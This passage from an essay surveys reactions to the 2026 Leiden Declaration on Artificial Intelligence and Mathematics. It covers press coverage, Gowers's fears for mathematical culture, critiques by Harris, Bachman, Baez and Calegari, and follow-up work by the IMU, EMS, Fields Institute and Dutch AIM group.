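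Each version has some basis in the text, but the last is the least accurate, because the request about training data is in the advice to mathematical organisations, not the appeal to industry. "The world's mathematicians" also overstated who was behind the declaration, which had the support of sixteen authors, the IMU's leaders and the people who had signed by then. Scientific American's word "rules" is more accurate, though nobody enforces them.

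The Chinese newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报) covered the declaration in *16位数学家发布《宣言》* (2026), using the headline to tell readers to be careful of AI. It based the article on a report in *Science* and wrote that sixteen mathematicians had turned their unease into a public plea for help.

Members of the working group disliked this description. Michael Harris insisted in the subheading of Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* that the declaration was not a "public cry for help!" Kra said it was a wake-up call, not a belated reaction or a cry for help. Their objection is justified, because people who cry for help want somebody else to act, and nineteen of the twenty-three recommendations are for mathematicians, their organisations and their funders.

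Several European newspapers focused instead on who has control. The headline in the Dutch paper NRC was a plea not to let big tech decide which mathematics matters, and Le Monde described the declaration as an appeal to regain control over AI. Harris has spoken about the declaration in similar terms, but some of his co-authors were enthusiastic about AI.

David Holmes, a Leiden mathematician in the working group, asked in the local paper why students should still have to learn things if ChatGPT can solve them. Most of the coverage ignored this question, and the declaration doesn't answer it. It worries one of the declaration's best-known critics more than any other question.

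### The fear that mathematical culture could die

Gowers took part in the Leiden workshop but decided not to sign. He had few outright disagreements with the text, but it contained confident assertions and recommendations in several places where he felt uncertain, so he preferred to set out his own views. He said he was very glad the declaration existed and that it had made people think about the right issues. He raised specific doubts about reliability, authorship, journals and autonomy, but was more concerned about the possible destruction of mathematical culture.

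He explains the danger with a thought experiment. In the first scenario, there is no AI, and a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. In the second, nobody dies, but AI has removed people's motivation to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature would be much larger and hardly anyone would understand it. Most of mathematics would be like the few areas today that exist only in old papers nobody reads.

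The comparison is effective because it shows that a library is not enough. The loss in Gowers's second world would be just as great if a proof assistant had certified every theorem. The comparison also depends on the assumption that people would stop learning mathematics if they could no longer hope to prove something first. Many people learn chess or a musical instrument with no prospect of being the best. But they do so mostly as a hobby, whereas keeping research mathematics alive takes paid, full-time experts.

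In one sentence of its fifth threat, the working group warns that broader understanding of the field "may be permanently lost", but none of the twenty-three recommendations deals directly with how to keep training experts. This omission is more serious than most of the points critics have raised, since the working group itself says the threats fall hardest on students.

Gowers tentatively suggests that future mathematicians might choose a small part of the vast number of AI-generated results and write a book about it that others enjoy. But he suspects that AI could soon write the ideal textbook for each reader. People would then learn mathematics alone and lose the pleasure of discussing it with someone who knows the same things. A benevolent AI system could fix this by teaching many people the same topics, but he notes that a system capable of such social engineering would raise safety issues.

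Gowers thinks AI might become better than mathematicians at all of mathematics within two or three years, but that they could be lucky and have considerably longer. Some people consider the shorter timeline obvious. GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, from a single prompt, a problem he liked and had thought hard about. He found this "not particularly pleasant", but he was also glad to have the answers, much as he is when another mathematician solves one of his favourite problems.

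Harris replied on Silicon Reckoner in August. He compared the declaration's ethical basis to Aristotle's idea of the common good and cheerfully admitted that there was "nothing rational about that". Others have designed political systems just as logically on opposite foundations. Harris therefore sees a mathematics without mathematicians as a political vision too, and he points out that Gowers has been developing a version of it since 1999. Gowers presents it as a prediction that does not make him happy.

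Gowers and Harris may disagree less than this exchange suggests. Gowers wants mathematicians to resist the loss of expertise, which is also a political aim. They differ mainly over how much mathematicians can still prevent, and whether they should give up some customs, such as the ownership of theorems, to save the rest.

### Does it protect the right things?

In a piece titled *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman agrees that the declaration expresses most mathematicians' values well, but he objects that its recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than those values. He sees it as essentially a restatement of long-established norms and a call to stop AI from disrupting them.

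This is a fair criticism of some recommendations. Publishing in peer-reviewed journals and attaching a person's name to a theorem are customs that mathematicians could replace without giving up proof or understanding. But it is a poor criticism of the recommendations on disclosure, open science and formal verification, which all make arguments easier to check and so are valuable under any system of publication.

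Bachman's distinction is also less clear if culture includes the community itself. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who signed, argued in a statement on the declaration that the goal of research is human understanding, so mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. Dahlgren welcomed the declaration for a similar reason in *The Leiden Declaration*. She recalled an interview in which the mathematician Olga Paris-Romaskevich considered whether she would do mathematics alone on a desert island and concluded that she does it to share it with others.

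Scholze and Dahlgren see the community as part of what makes mathematics worth doing. Gowers would agree, although he is willing to give up journals and personal credit to preserve it. The useful question is therefore which customs the community needs. Seminars, supervision and textbooks pass on expertise. The present system of journals is much less obviously necessary for anyone's understanding.

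The third threat the declaration lists is that AI may "disturb the current system of incentives". The mathematical physicist John Baez supports the declaration, but he considers that system badly flawed already and doesn't think mathematicians should aim to preserve it. He wants them to improve it themselves instead of letting outsiders corrupt it, as he believes university administrators and a few powerful publishers have done for decades. Gowers is similarly relaxed about disruption to hiring and funding, though he worries about people without access to good models.

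In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the University of Chicago number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) called the papers OpenAI released in October atrociously written and said they violated the community's expectations about attribution. But he thought mathematicians were wasting effort on companies worth trillions of dollars when they have far more control over their own hiring, publishing and training of students. He also rejected the idea that AI could use up the subject. Even if AI solved every problem in the Langlands program, a huge network of conjectures about numbers and symmetry, it would in his view be as naive to call number theory finished as to say that the periodic table finished chemistry.

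The working group had mostly followed this advice before Calegari gave it, addressing the great majority of its recommendations to mathematicians and their institutions. It wrote at length about publishing but made no direct recommendation on hiring or training, two of the three areas he names. Baez's complaint has the same cause, which is that the group agreed AI might distort careers but did not say what a better career system would look like.

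Other critics found the declaration too weak. The most radical alternative is Weinreich's call for total opposition to AI, which led to the Association for Human Mathematics. Stronger wording would probably have pleased the association's members but lost the support of several of the sixteen authors. It would also have made the IMU's endorsement less likely, and without it the declaration would have reached far fewer people.

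### Philadelphia

The declaration had its largest audience at the International Congress of Mathematicians, from 23 to 30 July. The IMU (2026) reported that 3,170 people attended and AI was among the strongest themes of the congress. Tao discussed the declaration in his public lecture on 24 July. Jim Portegies presented it two days later in a panel on research and publishing, which also included a talk by Lynn Heller on fraudulent papers. That same day, Gowers published his reasons for not signing.

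The IMU concluded from these discussions that mathematicians should engage actively with AI, without dismissing its possibilities or ignoring questions about correctness and access. This position is milder than the declaration's and close to what the European Mathematical Society wanted. The IMU has also made "Mathematics, AI and our future" the theme of the next International Day of Mathematics, in March 2027.

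In the newsletter that reported on the congress, Carolina Araujo and Hélène Barcelo, who lead the IMU's Committee for Women in Mathematics, ended their column by stating that they had used AI for language editing and proofreading. This disclosure matches the declaration's first recommendation, but they didn't say whether the declaration had prompted it.

### From advice to rules

Turning the recommendations into rules has been slower. The Fields Institute in Toronto held online panels on the declaration from 22 September to 17 November, covering two or three recommendations in each session. It described the recommendations as "open problems in practice". For example, the working group asks authors to disclose their tools, but an editor who wants to require this still has to decide how much detail is enough and what to do about authors who refuse.

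The organisers' news page lists no journal or society that has adopted a rule based on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The London Mathematical Society already had its own policy on AI and publications, and its notice about the declaration links to that policy. The declaration has its most formal status at the IMU, whose Committee on Publishing includes it in its list of *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP*. Editors can cite it as the IMU's position, but they don't have to.

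Other groups have started work on matters the declaration left out. In October, participants in the Harvard CMSA summit recommended new publication formats for databases, interactive work and exposition, and proposed that large collaborations credit everyone who takes part. These proposals would help the people Gowers wants to reward, who explain results instead of finding them. The participants wanted formal proof to supplement existing practice, and experts in each subject to guide the building of formal libraries. A similar summit in September dealt with doctoral education.

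The European Mathematical Society has also moved from its position in August, when it declined to endorse other people's recommendations, partly because the technology was changing so fast. By November it was considering how to develop its own. *EMS Executive Committee Meets in Prague, 14–15 November 2026* (Juvonen, 2026) reports that the committee discussed setting up a small working group on mathematics and AI, which would begin with publishing and the training of researchers and could expand later.

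It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the declaration, because OpenAI's results in September and October gave every mathematical organisation a reason to act anyway. The declaration probably helped most by giving people, including those who disliked its answers, a common list of issues to discuss.

The Dutch draft *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), written by the chair and co-chair of a group called AIM, takes up Tao's idea that mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them. Journals, prizes and doctoral programmes all developed when correct proofs of hard results were rare. If proofs become easy to produce, Brune and van Erven expect the more valuable work to be explaining results, exploring the mathematics around a theorem and building shared formal libraries.

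Brune and van Erven also go further than the Leiden group on responsibility. They want humans to remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value, as well as for its correctness. Under that standard, an author could not simply rely on a proof assistant. They published the draft on 27 November for discussion at a workshop on 4 December, and plan to revise it in response to the participants' comments.
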